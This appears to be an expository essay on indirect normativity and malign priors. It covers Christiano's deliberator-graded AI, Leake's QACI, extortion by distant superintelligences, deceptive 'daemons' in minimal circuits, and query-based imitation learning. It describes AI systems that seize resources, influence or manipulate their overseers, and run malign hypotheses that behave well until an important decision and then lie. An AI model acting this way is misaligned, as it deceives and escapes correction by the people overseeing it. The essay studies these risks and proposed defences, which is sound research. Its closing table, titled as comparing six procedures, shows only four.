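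Even an AI that would eventually understand U, which some participants called an "eventually-Friendly AI", might do great damage first. It begins with almost no idea of what its goal requires, but resources are useful for nearly any goal, so it might seize them and destroy the human world before learning that this had low value under U. Another participant replied that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would raise U should also see that it must do so without destroying anything. This participant was more worried that an AI with modest hardware would never manage to do anything.

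The reply is convincing for harms as obvious as destroying a city, but less so for irreversible choices that people have not yet formed an opinion about. Asking people would not help with those choices, which are the ones the deliberation was supposed to settle.

### How the AI could influence the deliberators

Because the deliberators grade the AI, its predictable behaviour might lead them to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. The participant who raised this objection in 2012 briefly thought it was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whether the deliberators output a number or a description of good values.

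The AI could influence the deliberators without sending them a message. Suppose they are choosing between two rules for scoring it. The strict rule gives a high score only if humanity flourishes, and the lax rule gives one if the AI leaves Earth alone. They work out that this AI would do nothing useful under the strict rule but would leave Earth alone under the lax one. They prefer that to nothing, so they choose the lax rule. The AI gets a high score for very little work because they predicted it would refuse to do more.

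In reply, another participant proposed defending the deliberators by giving their program no input and not letting it run the AI. This reverses the usual idea of keeping a dangerous AI in a box, since here the deliberators are inside the box and have to keep the AI out. The objector accepted the point.

The deliberators must eventually let the AI in to grade it, so the participant who proposed keeping it out said that the AI should be able to affect its grade by behaving well or badly, but not to influence the people still deciding how to grade it. The objector thought Christiano saw this only as a rule of thumb for safety, which the deliberators could drop once they understood enough theory to examine the AI safely.

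Keeping the AI out of the deliberation protects well against an AI that would manipulate or attack the deliberators. It does not fully protect them against a stubborn one, because they might predict its stubbornness without running it and concede to it. In the same way, a shopkeeper can lower a price for a customer who is known never to pay more, even before the customer comes in. The deliberators could avoid this by choosing the grading rule before thinking about how the AI would respond, but they might then choose one that works badly for the AI they have.

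A commenter described the scheme as a trade between an AI that can act in our world but cares only about the number the deliberators output, and deliberators who care about our world but cannot act in it. If all goes well, the AI makes our world a good place and the deliberators give it a high number in return. The trade depends on the deliberators wanting something for us. If they turn out to be selfish, or conclude that selfishness is right, they might ask the AI to benefit the simulated people instead of the living ones.

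### Extortion by distant agents

An AI could predict the deliberators perfectly and still end up serving someone who had extorted them. Extortion means threatening to do something the victim hates unless the victim complies. It usually requires contact, but distant agents might be able to extort a victim without contact if they and the victim can predict each other's actions.

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* gives the example of an AI that models a paperclip maximizer, an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI concludes that the maximizer will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same goal and hides this from its programmers. The maximizer has a reason to make the threat only if it expects the AI to give in. If the AI would predictably refuse, the maximizer gains nothing from the threat and may use up resources carrying it out.

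A commenter on the Arbital page was not worried about an AI simulating a hostile superintelligence. The commenter argued that by the time an AI had enough computing power to do so, it would also be thinking carefully about which thoughts were safe. The reply was that designers might deliberately build a powerful AI whose goals keep it from using most of its abilities, and that such an AI could contain a smaller hostile mind without that restraint.

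According to Arbital, the first advanced AI should preferably not think about aliens at all, because no known task for a limited AI requires it. An AI that predicts Christiano's deliberators would have difficulty avoiding the subject, because the deliberators may well study other civilisations.

In a later LessWrong post, a critic claimed to have found a new argument against Christiano's approach and reported that Christiano agreed it was serious. The critic did not publish the argument because it involved a kind of threat that the site banned people from discussing. Some readers said they had worked it out, but they discussed it privately, and one was unsure they had found the same argument. The post is evidence that Christiano took a problem of this kind seriously, but outsiders cannot use it to judge how strong the argument was.

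Yudkowsky replied that extortion was not a special problem for Christiano's approach, though he thought the approach was on the wrong track for other reasons. He wrote that extortion could subvert any AI with a logical decision theory, the kind that lets Christiano's AI treat its choices as affecting U. It could also subvert an AI that considers only what its actions cause, if that AI met agents who could credibly commit to a threat. He added that nobody yet knew how to describe a stable situation in which agents have no reason to make such threats.

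If Yudkowsky is right, designers cannot avoid extortion just by writing down an AI's values. But defining those values indirectly lets an extortionist target the deliberators as well as the AI. An AI with fixed values that gave in might take one bad action and keep its values, whereas an AI whose deliberators gave in would have the wrong goal from the start.

Another commenter replied that the deliberators could notice any problem people can notice now. They could refuse to bargain with anyone until they were ready, and avoid tools they did not understand. On this view, only a problem that nobody can solve would count against leaving the matter to them. The commenter also doubted that blackmail really differs from hard bargaining. If it doesn't, the deliberators mainly need to learn to bargain well.

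This is a good reply for careful deliberators who know about the danger from the start. If they first discover it while studying a civilisation that wants to threaten them, they may already know enough about the threat for it to work. The commenter also noted that the AI might bargain badly and give up on the deliberators' goal. The deliberators could not prevent this, because they do not choose the decision theory the AI starts with.

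People have also wondered whether they could influence a hostile AI in the same ways. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea of doing this with simulations to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. It also cites the AI researcher Nate Soares, who argues that decision theory will not save humanity from such an AI. If a hostile AI could safely ignore people who might be simulating it, a well-designed AI might be able to ignore distant agents for similar reasons. But the distant agents could have far more computing power than humanity and run many more simulations.

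### Finding a person by a stored file

An AI's values may refer to something in the world, such as "the people who programmed me". Yudkowsky warns that distant agents could then simulate so many similar AIs that the AI thinks it is probably one of them. It would then think that "the people who programmed me" probably refers to whoever the agents put in the simulation. The agents would gain even more if the AI merely expected them to run the simulations, because they would not have to run any.

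Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), depends heavily on a reference of this kind. Orthogonal, Leake's research organisation, describes QACI as its best candidate for a goal to give an AI. A computer generates a very large file of random data, and a person who knows the plan reads it soon afterwards. QACI is defined in terms of what this person would have written over the next week or so if the file had contained a question instead.

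The question might be how to score the actions an AI could take. A week is too short to settle this, so the person can respond with a formula that refers to another run of the same week, in which the file contains notes from the first. Many such runs could make up a long deliberation. The last response is a function that scores each possible action. In the simplest version, the AI chooses one action, such as a computer command, and then stops. Leake expects this action to build and launch a better AI.

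Unlike Christiano's deliberators, this person does not have to watch the AI and grade it, because the week takes place before anyone launches the AI. This is a more useful safeguard than Leake's other one, which is to make the scoring program ignore all input. Ignoring input fixes the program's result in advance, so the AI cannot steer it. That is not enough by itself, because the result of Christiano's U is also fixed in advance and still depends on the AI's conduct. QACI does not solve the problem of missing feedback, because during the real week nobody answers the question.

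The definition uses the file as an address for the person, so it doesn't need a brain recording. Imagine a complete description of the world at one moment, *w*. One program, *f*, splits it into the file, *b*, and everything else, *r*. A second program, *g*, puts the world back together with a different file, *b′*:

*f*(*w*) = (*b*, *r*) and *g*(*b′*, *r*) = *w′*.

Given the altered world *w′*, *f* has to find *b′* in it. The definition covers every pair of programs that can do this and gives more weight to simple, fast pairs.

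The definition favours simple programs because *f* could otherwise just contain a copy of the file. For a one-gigabyte file, that would add about 8 billion bits to the program. A program that reads the file from a computer's memory only has to specify where and when to look, which might take a few hundred bits. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to programs that find the file in the world. Leake also proposes that the definition look for a second large piece of data, such as a copy of Wikipedia, to help identify the right world. *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, by Leake and Persson, gives a more complete version of the mathematics.

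The definition is weak because anyone with a copy of the file can create another place that matches. Agents in another universe could simulate Earth, copy the file and put it on a simulated desk in front of somebody who shares their aims. The definition would then count that person's answer too. If the agents stored their copy where a very short program could find it, they might get more weight than the real person, much as agents in a malign hypothesis do.

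Leake distinguishes accidental matches from adversarial ones and expects the accidental ones to do little harm. Suppose the real person has 30 per cent of the weight and accidental matches share the rest. The matches' scores would be more or less random and would mostly cancel out, so the AI would probably choose an action the real person rated highly. But if one group of agents had the other 70 per cent, all its scores could favour the same action, and the AI would probably choose that action.

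The agents could also fake the answer without altering the question. The definition searches the futures of the altered world for a file that looks like a reply, and a hostile AI launched in one of those futures could fill every computer it controls with such files. Leake suggests adding to each genuine reply a long signature calculated from the reply and from information specific to our world. This makes accidental matches very unlikely, but an AI that knew how to calculate the signature could add it to its own files. The definition therefore also favours replies that come soon after the question, in the hope that the person will have answered before any such AI exists.

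Favouring early replies does not help if someone launches a hostile AI during the week. This may be very unlikely in any one run, but a long deliberation needs many runs. If the chance were one in a million each time, a million independent runs would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such AI. The person could have several runs check one another, which would catch ordinary accidents, such as a truck hitting the person in one run. But a hostile AI might write a reply that persuaded or manipulated the people in the other runs, and Leake lists this as an unsolved problem.

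The definition also makes it somewhat harder to fake the file by giving less weight to events that take longer to compute. The weight falls with roughly the square of the number of steps, so if agents act ten times later, their weight is divided by about 100. This is the same as making their program about 7 bits longer, which is a small penalty if they can save dozens of bits by choosing a convenient place for the file.

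Agents might not even need to simulate Earth. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Agents could generate the file at random from quantum events, and in some branch they would get the right one. Leake does not know whether this would let them forge any file.

Lengthening the file doesn't help if the real file also comes from quantum noise. Each extra bit halves the share of branches in which the agents succeed, but it also halves the share in which the real computer generated the file, so the ratio between the two stays the same. A copy of Wikipedia should work better, because a history like ours is far more likely than random noise to produce an encyclopedia. However, agents who can simulate histories like ours could still get one.

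Leake hopes that during the deliberation the person will work out a decision theory that deals with adversarial matches. This resembles the reply that deliberators can notice whatever people notice now, but it is weaker here because if the definition picks out the wrong person, the AI will follow that person's answer regardless of what the right person worked out. If both answers have some weight, the right person's answer still has some influence. Leake suggests combining the competing answers with a bargaining rule designed to resist threats, which might at least prevent the adversarial agents from gaining more than their share.

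## Proposed defences against captured predictions

Solomonoff induction can't make the anthropic update that gives malign hypotheses their extra weight, so researchers have looked for predictors that can. They have also considered penalising the long computations that simulate whole universes, restricting the kinds of hypothesis a predictor can use, and consulting a person when the predictor's hypotheses give conflicting predictions.

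### Building in the anthropic update

A naturalised predictor would assume that it is a physical object of a particular design, and would predict what usually happens to objects of that design after they receive the same data. It would give no weight to the possibility that its data come from inside a star, so agents elsewhere could not gain an advantage over it by ignoring that possibility.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that this gives the agents a new way to capture predictions. In the sealed-room case, aliens could guess what recording the woman's colleagues will give their predictor, build many predictors of the same design, and give each one that recording followed by a message that serves the aliens. If there is one real sealed room and the aliens build 999 of these predictors, 99.9 per cent of the predictors with that recording go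 on to receive the aliens' message. The real predictor has no information that distinguishes it from the others, so it predicts the message with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The designers could try to make their predictor disregard anything inside a simulation, but the aliens could then use real planets instead. With so many galaxies available, they could turn some planets into "zoos" that closely resemble Earth, each with its own woman in a sealed room, and use tiny robots to influence what she types. Looking for signs of a simulation wouldn't help, because these planets are as physical as ours.

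A zoo's inhabitants still have less influence than people on the original Earth, who might settle a large part of the universe, because the aliens would keep the zoos under control. A predictor could therefore weight each possible situation by its influence. If each of the 999 zoos has a millionth of the original's influence, together they get only about a thousandth of the weight, so the predictor expects the woman's real answer.

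To do this, the predictor needs a measure of influence before it has learned anything about the world, and the aliens can exploit any mistake in that measure. If the predictor treats a useless region of space as valuable, the aliens can make the zoos look important by giving them control of it, and they lose nothing by doing so. According to the post, a good enough measure is unlikely to be found, and Christiano was also pessimistic about finding one. An AI that predicts U faces a further difficulty, because one of the questions the deliberators are supposed to answer is which parts of the universe matter.

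Kosoy replied that nobody needs to design the measure by hand, because an agent with the right values would act as though it were on the original Earth, where its choices matter more. But the agent would still have to learn the right values, and malign hypotheses could distort that learning too.

### Penalising long computations

Unlike the universal prior, a speed prior takes running time into account. In a simple version, a program that is ℓ bits long and takes *t* steps has the weight

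2^(−ℓ) / *t*,

so doubling its running time costs it as much as adding one bit to its length. This counts against zoos, which need a whole universe around them, and favours programs that model only the woman and her room.

The penalty in this version is mild. Suppose simulating a universe takes 10^120 steps and modelling the woman directly takes 10^20. The universe simulation is 10^100 times slower, so its penalty is about 332 bits larger. The direct model has more weight only if its description is less than 332 bits longer than the universe's, and a description of one particular brain could easily take billions of bits. A harsher penalty, such as one bit for every million steps, would exclude the universe. But it would also penalise the direct model by 10^14 bits, and a crude set of rules about what people tend to say might then outweigh it. The designers would have to find a penalty that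 excludes universes without excluding good models of people.

*Some problems with making induction benign* doubts that a speed prior would be enough, because a malign hypothesis may not have to run a universe. A short, fast program could contain some laws of physics and a general method for estimating things that would take too long to calculate. It could then infer that Earth is probably in a zoo whose owners probably want the woman to give a certain answer.

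A commenter asked whether this program would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they would send. The commenter also couldn't see how an Earth that aliens interfere with could have more weight than one they leave alone, unless there were many possible zoos, each with nearly as much weight as the real Earth. If each zoo had a handicap of 20 bits, for example, it would take just over a million of them to match the real Earth's weight.

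The doubt about simulation is most convincing when the aliens' message is long and intricate. When the woman chooses between two options, the program only has to estimate which one the aliens would prefer.

### Networks and circuits that cannot hide a universe

Designers could also restrict the hypotheses a predictor can use, but this might not be enough. *Some problems with making induction benign* notes that a large enough convolutional neural network could run the Game of Life, so it might have the same problem as Solomonoff induction. Networks of this kind are commonly used to process images, and they apply the same small set of adjustable weights at every position in the image. Updating a million cells for 1,000 ticks takes a billion calculations, but the network has to learn the rule only once.

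Christiano suggested that neural networks without this kind of weight sharing are probably benign. Such a network would need separate weights for each of the billion calculations, and training would have to set them all correctly, so simulating an inhabited universe would be an extremely inefficient way to predict anything. The suggestion doesn't cover today's language models because they apply the same weights at every position in a text.

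Logic circuits are a simpler setting for the same idea. A circuit without loops uses each gate once, so its size reflects how much computation it does. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a part that pursues goals of its own. One reason to doubt this is that a treacherous circuit needs gates to check whether it is time to misbehave, and it would be smaller without them. However, the daemon might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the smaller circuit, and this possibility rules out most of the obvious ways to prove that one exists.

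*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that small circuits can still be dangerous. It considers a circuit that must handle many different learning problems, such as classifying images after seeing a few examples of each kind. The circuit could store a ready-made solution to every problem, but each extra problem would then require more gates. A learning algorithm takes a fixed number of gates, so with enough problems, the smallest circuit should contain one.

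That learning algorithm will need little computation to find a solution that works, but the solution may not be small or fast. Making the circuit small doesn't force it to look for small solutions. It might instead look for short programs, and on some problem the shortest program that works might be malign. The circuit would then run the malign program, even though none of its own gates was there to deceive anyone.

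A commenter questioned whether the smallest circuit would learn, since the good policy a learner would find could be built into the circuit instead. Hubinger replied that this becomes impractical for large families of problems. For example, it is hard to imagine a quicker way to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped curve than to keep moving downhill. The commenter agreed that a complete table of answers would be too large, but still expected a collection of good rules of thumb to beat a search.

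Another commenter noticed that the formal proof never uses the assumption about learning. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, there is a single combined task whose smallest circuit misbehaves. The argument therefore depends on whether learning is a plausible source of the initial misbehaviour. Learning seems a more plausible source when predicting a long deliberation than in most tasks, because the deliberators will face problems that nobody can list in advance.

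### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

A predictor that can't exclude malign hypotheses could still ask for help whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proved that a method of this kind can work. Its AI, the imitator, tries to imitate a particular person, the demonstrator, and can hand any decision back to her.

The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a starting weight. Whenever she makes a decision, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. To make a decision itself, it ranks the models by their current weights *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, and takes the *n*th model seriously if

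*w*ₙ ≥ α(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ),

where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and takes the action with that probability. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to decide.

Suppose the woman in the sealed room is the demonstrator and has to answer yes or no. The imitator has an honest model of her, a malign one and a crude one, and α is 5 per cent. All three have enough weight to count.

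| Model | Weight before | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Weight after she answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | 60% | 1% | 99% | 1.6% |
| Honest | 30% | 95% | 5% | 76.8% |
| Crude | 10% | 80% | 20% | 21.6% |

A predictor that averaged the three models by weight would give "no" a probability of about 63 per cent. The imitator uses the lowest figure in each column, so it answers "yes" with a probability of 1 per cent and "no" with a probability of 5 per cent. In the other 94 per cent of cases, it asks her. If she says yes, the malign model's weight falls below the 5 per cent threshold, and the imitator stops considering it.

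As long as the honest model is among those that count, the imitator can't choose an action without asking more often than the woman would choose it. A malign model can make it ask more questions, but can't make it do something she would never do. This protection depends on α. If α were 40 per cent, the honest model would need a weight of at least 36 per cent to count, but it has only 30. The malign model would be the only one left, and the imitator would answer "no" 99 per cent of the time without asking.

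### What the proofs guarantee

The main assumption is that one of the imitator's models is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues prove that if this model has a starting weight of *w*, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/*w*. For example, if *w* is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that chance is at most one in 1,000.

The other central result limits how often the imitator asks. Let θ be its probability of asking at a given step, and let *A* be the number of possible actions. The expected total of θ³ over all future steps is at most

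*A* α^(−3) (24/*w* + 12).

Because this total is finite, the imitator can't keep asking questions at a constant rate forever. It may still ask infinitely many, but they become rarer.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial example about a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had 531,441 models of her. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client ever left. About 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation, and the imitator queried the agent on an average of 487 of them, or roughly 4 per cent.

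The formula's limit is much looser than the imitator's actual result on this example. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula limits the total of θ³ to about 2 × 10^50, which is useless for a run of 32,768 steps.

A further theorem concerns disasters. If an action affects events in the same way whoever chooses it, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. With the restaurant figures, however, the theorem is informative only for events that would have a probability below one in 10^(10^19) with the demonstrator in charge. The proofs show that this sort of protection is possible, but nobody could use the present figures to decide whether a system was safe. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the post that announced the paper, predicts that much tighter limits are possible.

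### How many questions it would take

The comments on that post focused on the number of questions the imitator would have to ask. One commenter imagined *N* models, only one of them honest, and *N* important decisions. At each decision, a different malign model disagrees with the honest one. The imitator can't tell which disagreement could lead to disaster, so it has to ask about all *N*. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/*w*, which would be very large because an exact model of a person would have a tiny starting weight.

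Another commenter sketched a better method for people whose behaviour is completely predictable. Suppose the designers know that the honest model has a starting weight of at least δ and that all the malign models together have at most ε. If the models that predict one answer outweigh those that predict the other by more than ε, the malign ones can't have changed the result, and the predictor can answer by itself. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then roughly

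log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If the malign models have at most a thousandth of the weight and the honest one has at least a millionth, that comes to about a thousand questions.

The commenter who raised the problem accepted this, but thought ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, the honest model could easily be 100 bits longer than an effective malign one, which would mean about 10^30 questions. The computation needed to run all the models might grow by the same factor, whereas efficient AI systems probably run only one hypothesis most of the time.

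One of the paper's authors was more optimistic, arguing that a malign model has to work out the truth before it can decide when to lie, so the part that works out the truth should be shorter than the whole and could serve as an honest model. The critic replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. The critic had used similar reasoning to argue that malign hypotheses can be simple.

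The author also argued that many malign models would choose the same few moments to lie, because some decisions matter much more than others. One question could then eliminate all of them. The critic answered that if the models expected this, some would choose less crowded moments. If people were willing to answer a billion questions and there were more than a billion capable malign models, the imitator would probably still fail to catch a lie told at about the billionth-best opportunity. The author and the critic didn't settle the question, and a predictor's designers would have no obvious way to measure ε/δ beforehand.

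### Nobody to ask

In the sealed-room case, the woman's colleagues can always get her real answer by waiting a year for her to finish. When the honest and malign hypotheses disagree about U, the imitator's method calls for the deliberators to decide, but there are no deliberators.

The AI could ask a living person instead, but her answer wouldn't show which hypotheses correctly predict what she would conclude after several centuries of deliberation. If the AI did nothing whenever its hypotheses disagreed, it would avoid being misled, but it might do nothing about the questions the deliberation was meant to settle.

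The construction also conflicts with the assumption that one model is exactly right. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* explains that the imitator can contain an exact model of the demonstrator because it can be bigger than she is. Christiano's deliberators have a computer with unlimited speed and memory, so no real AI could be bigger than the deliberators and their computer combined.

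A commenter hoped to use the method on HCH, a different way to organise the deliberation. In this imagined arrangement, a person works briefly on a question and passes parts of it to copies of themselves, who do the same. A real person could answer any one of these smaller questions, but a long deliberation might contain a huge number of them, and a mistake in one could spoil the rest.

The commenter thought that, in a deliberation of *N* steps, the imitator's chance of causing a disaster might have to be within a factor of 1 + 1/*N* of the person's. The number of questions the real person has to answer would then grow at least in proportion to *N*, and the paper's author doubted that it could grow more slowly. A deliberation of a trillion steps might therefore require about a trillion answers from the person, so prediction would save very little work.

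### Kosoy's two-part analysis

Kosoy divides the problem into two parts in a comment on *Some problems with making induction benign*. Designers first have to make sure the true hypothesis has a weight near those of the malign ones. They then need an AI that acts sensibly while both kinds of hypothesis have substantial weight.

For the first part, she suggests letting hypotheses refer to the AI's own source code in few bits. An honest program could then specify a location by searching for where that code is running, instead of giving coordinates. If the reference to the source code took 20 bits and choosing among the places where it runs took another 40, the honest program in the earlier example would need 60 bits to locate the sensor instead of 327, and the agents' lead of 159 bits would become a deficit of 108. Designers could also supply ready-made descriptions of physics, or of how the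 AI's sensors work, that hypotheses could refer to in equally few bits.

For the second part, Kosoy imagines an AI that learns by watching a teacher. The honest and malign hypotheses agree most of the time about what the teacher will do, because the malign hypothesis loses weight whenever the AI sees that it predicted wrongly. The AI could therefore give little importance to periods when the hypotheses disagree, and learn what the teacher is trying to achieve in the periods when they agree. It would learn only instrumental goals, such as keeping people safe and keeping options open, which are useful for many ends. Another participant thought this was a decent approach if those goals were enough to get a better process started.

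An AI can't learn what U is from this method, because it never sees the deliberators reach their conclusion. But the method might produce an AI that keeps people alive and able to think for themselves, which would make predicting U less urgent.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* proposed another way to keep the true hypothesis competitive. The prior would sample the laws of physics from a distribution that favours short descriptions. It would sample the bridge rules, the instructions for locating the predictor's data, from a separate distribution that favours rules that are quick to run, even if they are long. Agents who put the data in a convenient place would then gain much less, because honest programs could use long bridge rules without the usual penalty.

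A critic worried about relying on this, because the universal prior has flaws besides bridge rules. It lacks the anthropic update and depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Unless the designers found every flaw, an attacker might exploit one they missed. The proposer answered that many flaws would be harmless. A bias that favours a certain kind of universe would favour agents who evolved there, but those agents would probably share the bias and aim at universes like their own, which would leave them less able to compete with the true hypothesis about ours.

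A perfect prior may not exist. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that every prior expresses assumptions about the world that nobody can justify absolutely, and that in this sense no prior is truly universal. The designers would have to defend their assumptions as reasonable for the world they live in, which they could hardly do without relying on what they already believe about it.

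The critic preferred an AI that could notice whatever the agents in its hypotheses notice. If the agents realised that some decisions were especially important and concentrated on those, the AI would realise this too and adjust its beliefs. Its designers wouldn't have to anticipate every flaw, but nobody in the discussion knew how to build such an AI.

Accurate prediction would still leave some kinds of outside influence. *Formal inner alignment prospectus* (2021) discusses an AI that must predict what a villain called Dr Nefarious will do. If the prediction is correct, he can influence the people who rely on it by choosing his actions with them in mind. A prediction that didn't depend on what he would really do would be useless, so the only way to avoid his influence is not to ask about him. An AI that correctly predicted deliberators who had consulted someone like Dr Nefarious would pass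 on his influence.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy has also tried to get rid of bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, trace the need for these rules to the way an ordinary AI treats itself as separate from the world, which also makes it prone to odd beliefs. For example, "all the camera's pixels are black" is a very short description from the AI's point of view, so the AI gives noticeable weight to the idea that physics will change when this happens. If someone threw a towel over the camera, the AI would then be unsure whether gravity still worked.

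In their alternative, a hypothesis describes both physical events and the results of computations. A mathematical procedure called the bridge transform then determines which computations the physical world carries out. Roughly, the world carries out a computation if physical events would have been different had the result been different. For example, a calculator is multiplying seven by eight if its display would have changed had the product been different. The AI locates itself in the world by working out where its source code is running and with what inputs.

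The "infra-Bayesian" part of the name refers to handling uncertainty with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The AI prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Using a set also lets the AI use hypotheses that describe only some aspects of the world.

If this works, agents can no longer win by putting the sensor's data in a convenient place, because honest hypotheses don't need to describe where the data are. It presumably wouldn't remove every reason to suspect a simulation, since a very simple universe whose inhabitants really were running the AI's code would still be a serious possibility. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that an AI of this kind would learn faster or make fewer costly mistakes.

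Under the theory, the AI can never prefer that fewer computations take place, a strange consequence that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. If it cares only about itself, it must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and always welcome another copy of itself. They point out that humans don't seem to have preferences like this, because we can imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing.

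The monotonicity principle is particularly awkward for an AI that predicts a deliberation. People who worry about mind crime think that simulating a suffering person is worse than not doing so, and an AI that strictly obeyed the principle couldn't share that view. It would be better protected against agents who want to mislead it, but it would have no reason to avoid simulating people who suffer.

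Kosoy and Appel list several possible responses, including changing the theory and accepting the consequence. About a year later, one of them reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, reported little progress on its open problems, and still called monotonicity the strongest objection. Every solution the reviewer knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

Physicalism and the other changes to the AI's predictor also don't change the definition of U, so they can't help if the search for H has picked a program that the agents control. The designers would have to protect that search as well, perhaps with a speed penalty that favours direct models of the person's brain, but they would then have the same difficulties choosing a penalty.

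### Evidence from trained models

The argument is still theoretical. No one appears to have published a case of agents in a simulated universe taking control of a trained model's predictions, and none of the posts in the *Malign Prior Arguments* list has a title indicating an experiment.

Some researchers think deep learning resembles Solomonoff induction closely enough for the theory to be relevant. According to *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, a neural network can roughly approximate a universal computer with limited resources, with its weights as the program. Many more settings of the weights produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour, so training tends to find simple solutions. Even if this explains the preference for simplicity, Steiner's point that a network isn't influenced by programs it can't run would still apply.

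More practical evidence about asking for help comes from an experiment by Menda and others (2019), which Cohen and colleagues mention. The imitator handed control back to the demonstrator when several trained copies disagreed enough, and it became more robust. But the environment could restart after a failure, and the copies were making ordinary mistakes. Networks from the same training process also tend to behave alike, so if one were malign, the others might agree with it.

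A test that only samples a model's behaviour would have trouble finding a malign hypothesis, because the agents inside that hypothesis would behave well until an important decision. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are trying to estimate, before any catastrophe happens, how often a model would cause one. They want to calculate this from the model's internal structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what they have observed. One of them describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into parts that cannot work together against people.

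ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The algorithm works for networks with typical random weights, but training produces highly structured weights. The researchers hope to record this structure as training creates it, because it might be impossible to recover from the finished network. According to an overview of this work, they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to use such structure.

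The plan also needs a mathematically exact function that scores a model's behaviour, even if the function is far too slow to compute. Christiano's construction was an attempt at something like this. The overview favours a more modest kind of indirect normativity, in which an AI keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The future self is a real person who will eventually be able to answer, but the AI might influence their judgement in the meantime. ARC has hardly begun to work on the technical problem of preventing this.

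## What is gained and lost by modelling the deliberators less closely

An AI can predict a deliberator's conclusion by running a close model of her, or by estimating it from more general knowledge. A close model lets the AI read off the conclusion, which gives malign hypotheses less influence over the answer, but the model may be a moral patient. An estimate may harm nobody, but the less the AI works out about the deliberator herself, the more its answer depends on its prior, through which malign hypotheses influence it.

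### How the hazards pull against each other

Suppose an AI is trying to predict how a volunteer would answer a moral question after a year of thought. Engineers have built an emulation of her from a brain scan and checked it carefully. The AI gives 90 per cent of its weight to a malign hypothesis, which predicts that she will say "yes". It then runs the emulation for a year, and the emulation says "no". The AI has now observed that the malign hypothesis's prediction was false, so the hypothesis loses its influence over this question. But getting the answer required someone who may be conscious to spend a year in a simulation.

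If the AI had only estimated the answer, no simulated person would have experienced that year. But the AI would have been at least 90 per cent confident of a "yes" and would have acted on it.

Running a model of the deliberators helps only if the model is the right one. If engineers build an emulation from a brain scan and compare its parts with the brain, agents in other universes have little chance to interfere. An AI that only searches for the shortest program that fits a recording might instead run a program those agents control.

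Emulating most of a deliberation may not help much either. If it lasts 100 years and the AI emulates 99 of them, the emulated woman lives through nearly all of it, but agents can still lie about the last year.

Close modelling is therefore better suited to a deliberation short enough to run in full, such as ten years of reflection with ordinary books and computers, than to Christiano's, which no AI could finish.

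Some defences against one hazard make the other worse. Suppose the AI has a close model of the volunteer with 60 per cent of the weight, a rough but benign model with 10 per cent, and a malign hypothesis with 30 per cent. A nonperson predicate would not clear the close model. If the AI drops that model, the malign hypothesis has three-quarters of the remaining weight. This assumes that the malign hypothesis passes the same test. A program that simulated a whole civilisation should fail, but one that only reasoned in general terms about what distant agents want might pass.

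An AI can protect itself from a malign hypothesis by asking a real volunteer whenever its leading models disagree. But it has to work out what each model predicts before it can compare them, so if it compares 20 close models of the volunteer, it may create 20 people in the process.

### Where the trade-off fails

More detail can make both hazards worse. Suppose an AI suspects that agents in another universe are influencing its predictions, and simulates their civilisation in detail to find out what they want. If the civilisation has a billion members, the simulation may contain a billion moral patients. It may also reproduce any threat or false message the agents have prepared. The AI would have run both risks without learning anything about the volunteer.

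The hazards can also decrease together. A penalty on long computations makes it harder for agents to compete by simulating universes. It can also lead the AI to model the volunteer directly rather than simulate our whole history, in which case it would simulate one person instead of billions.

A rough model is good enough for easy questions, such as whether the volunteer will still condemn torture. If agents led the AI to predict that she would approve of it, the AI's supervisors would have a good chance of noticing. The conflict is sharpest on questions where people have no settled opinion, because the AI may need a close model to find the answer, and nobody would recognise a false answer.

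### Six procedures compared

Designers could use several methods to find out what people would conclude. Nobody has measured either hazard for any of these methods, so a comparison can only be rough.

| Procedure | Risk to moral patients | Exposure to malign hypotheses | Practicality | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a volunteer | High, if emulations can be conscious | Low, if the emulation is faithful and the run is complete | Impossible at present | Unlimited time and computing power for reflection |
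| Abstract prediction | Probably low | High on questions nobody can check | Possible now in crude forms | Detail, and a way to catch mistakes |
| Imitation by a language model | Probably low, but disputed | Unknown; the model's defaults can replace the person's views | Available now | Depth of reflection |
| Chain of delegation (2021) | Low, if the AI does not model possible people closely | Lower, because the AI can leave most questions until later | Depends on an unsolved problem | A precise definition |
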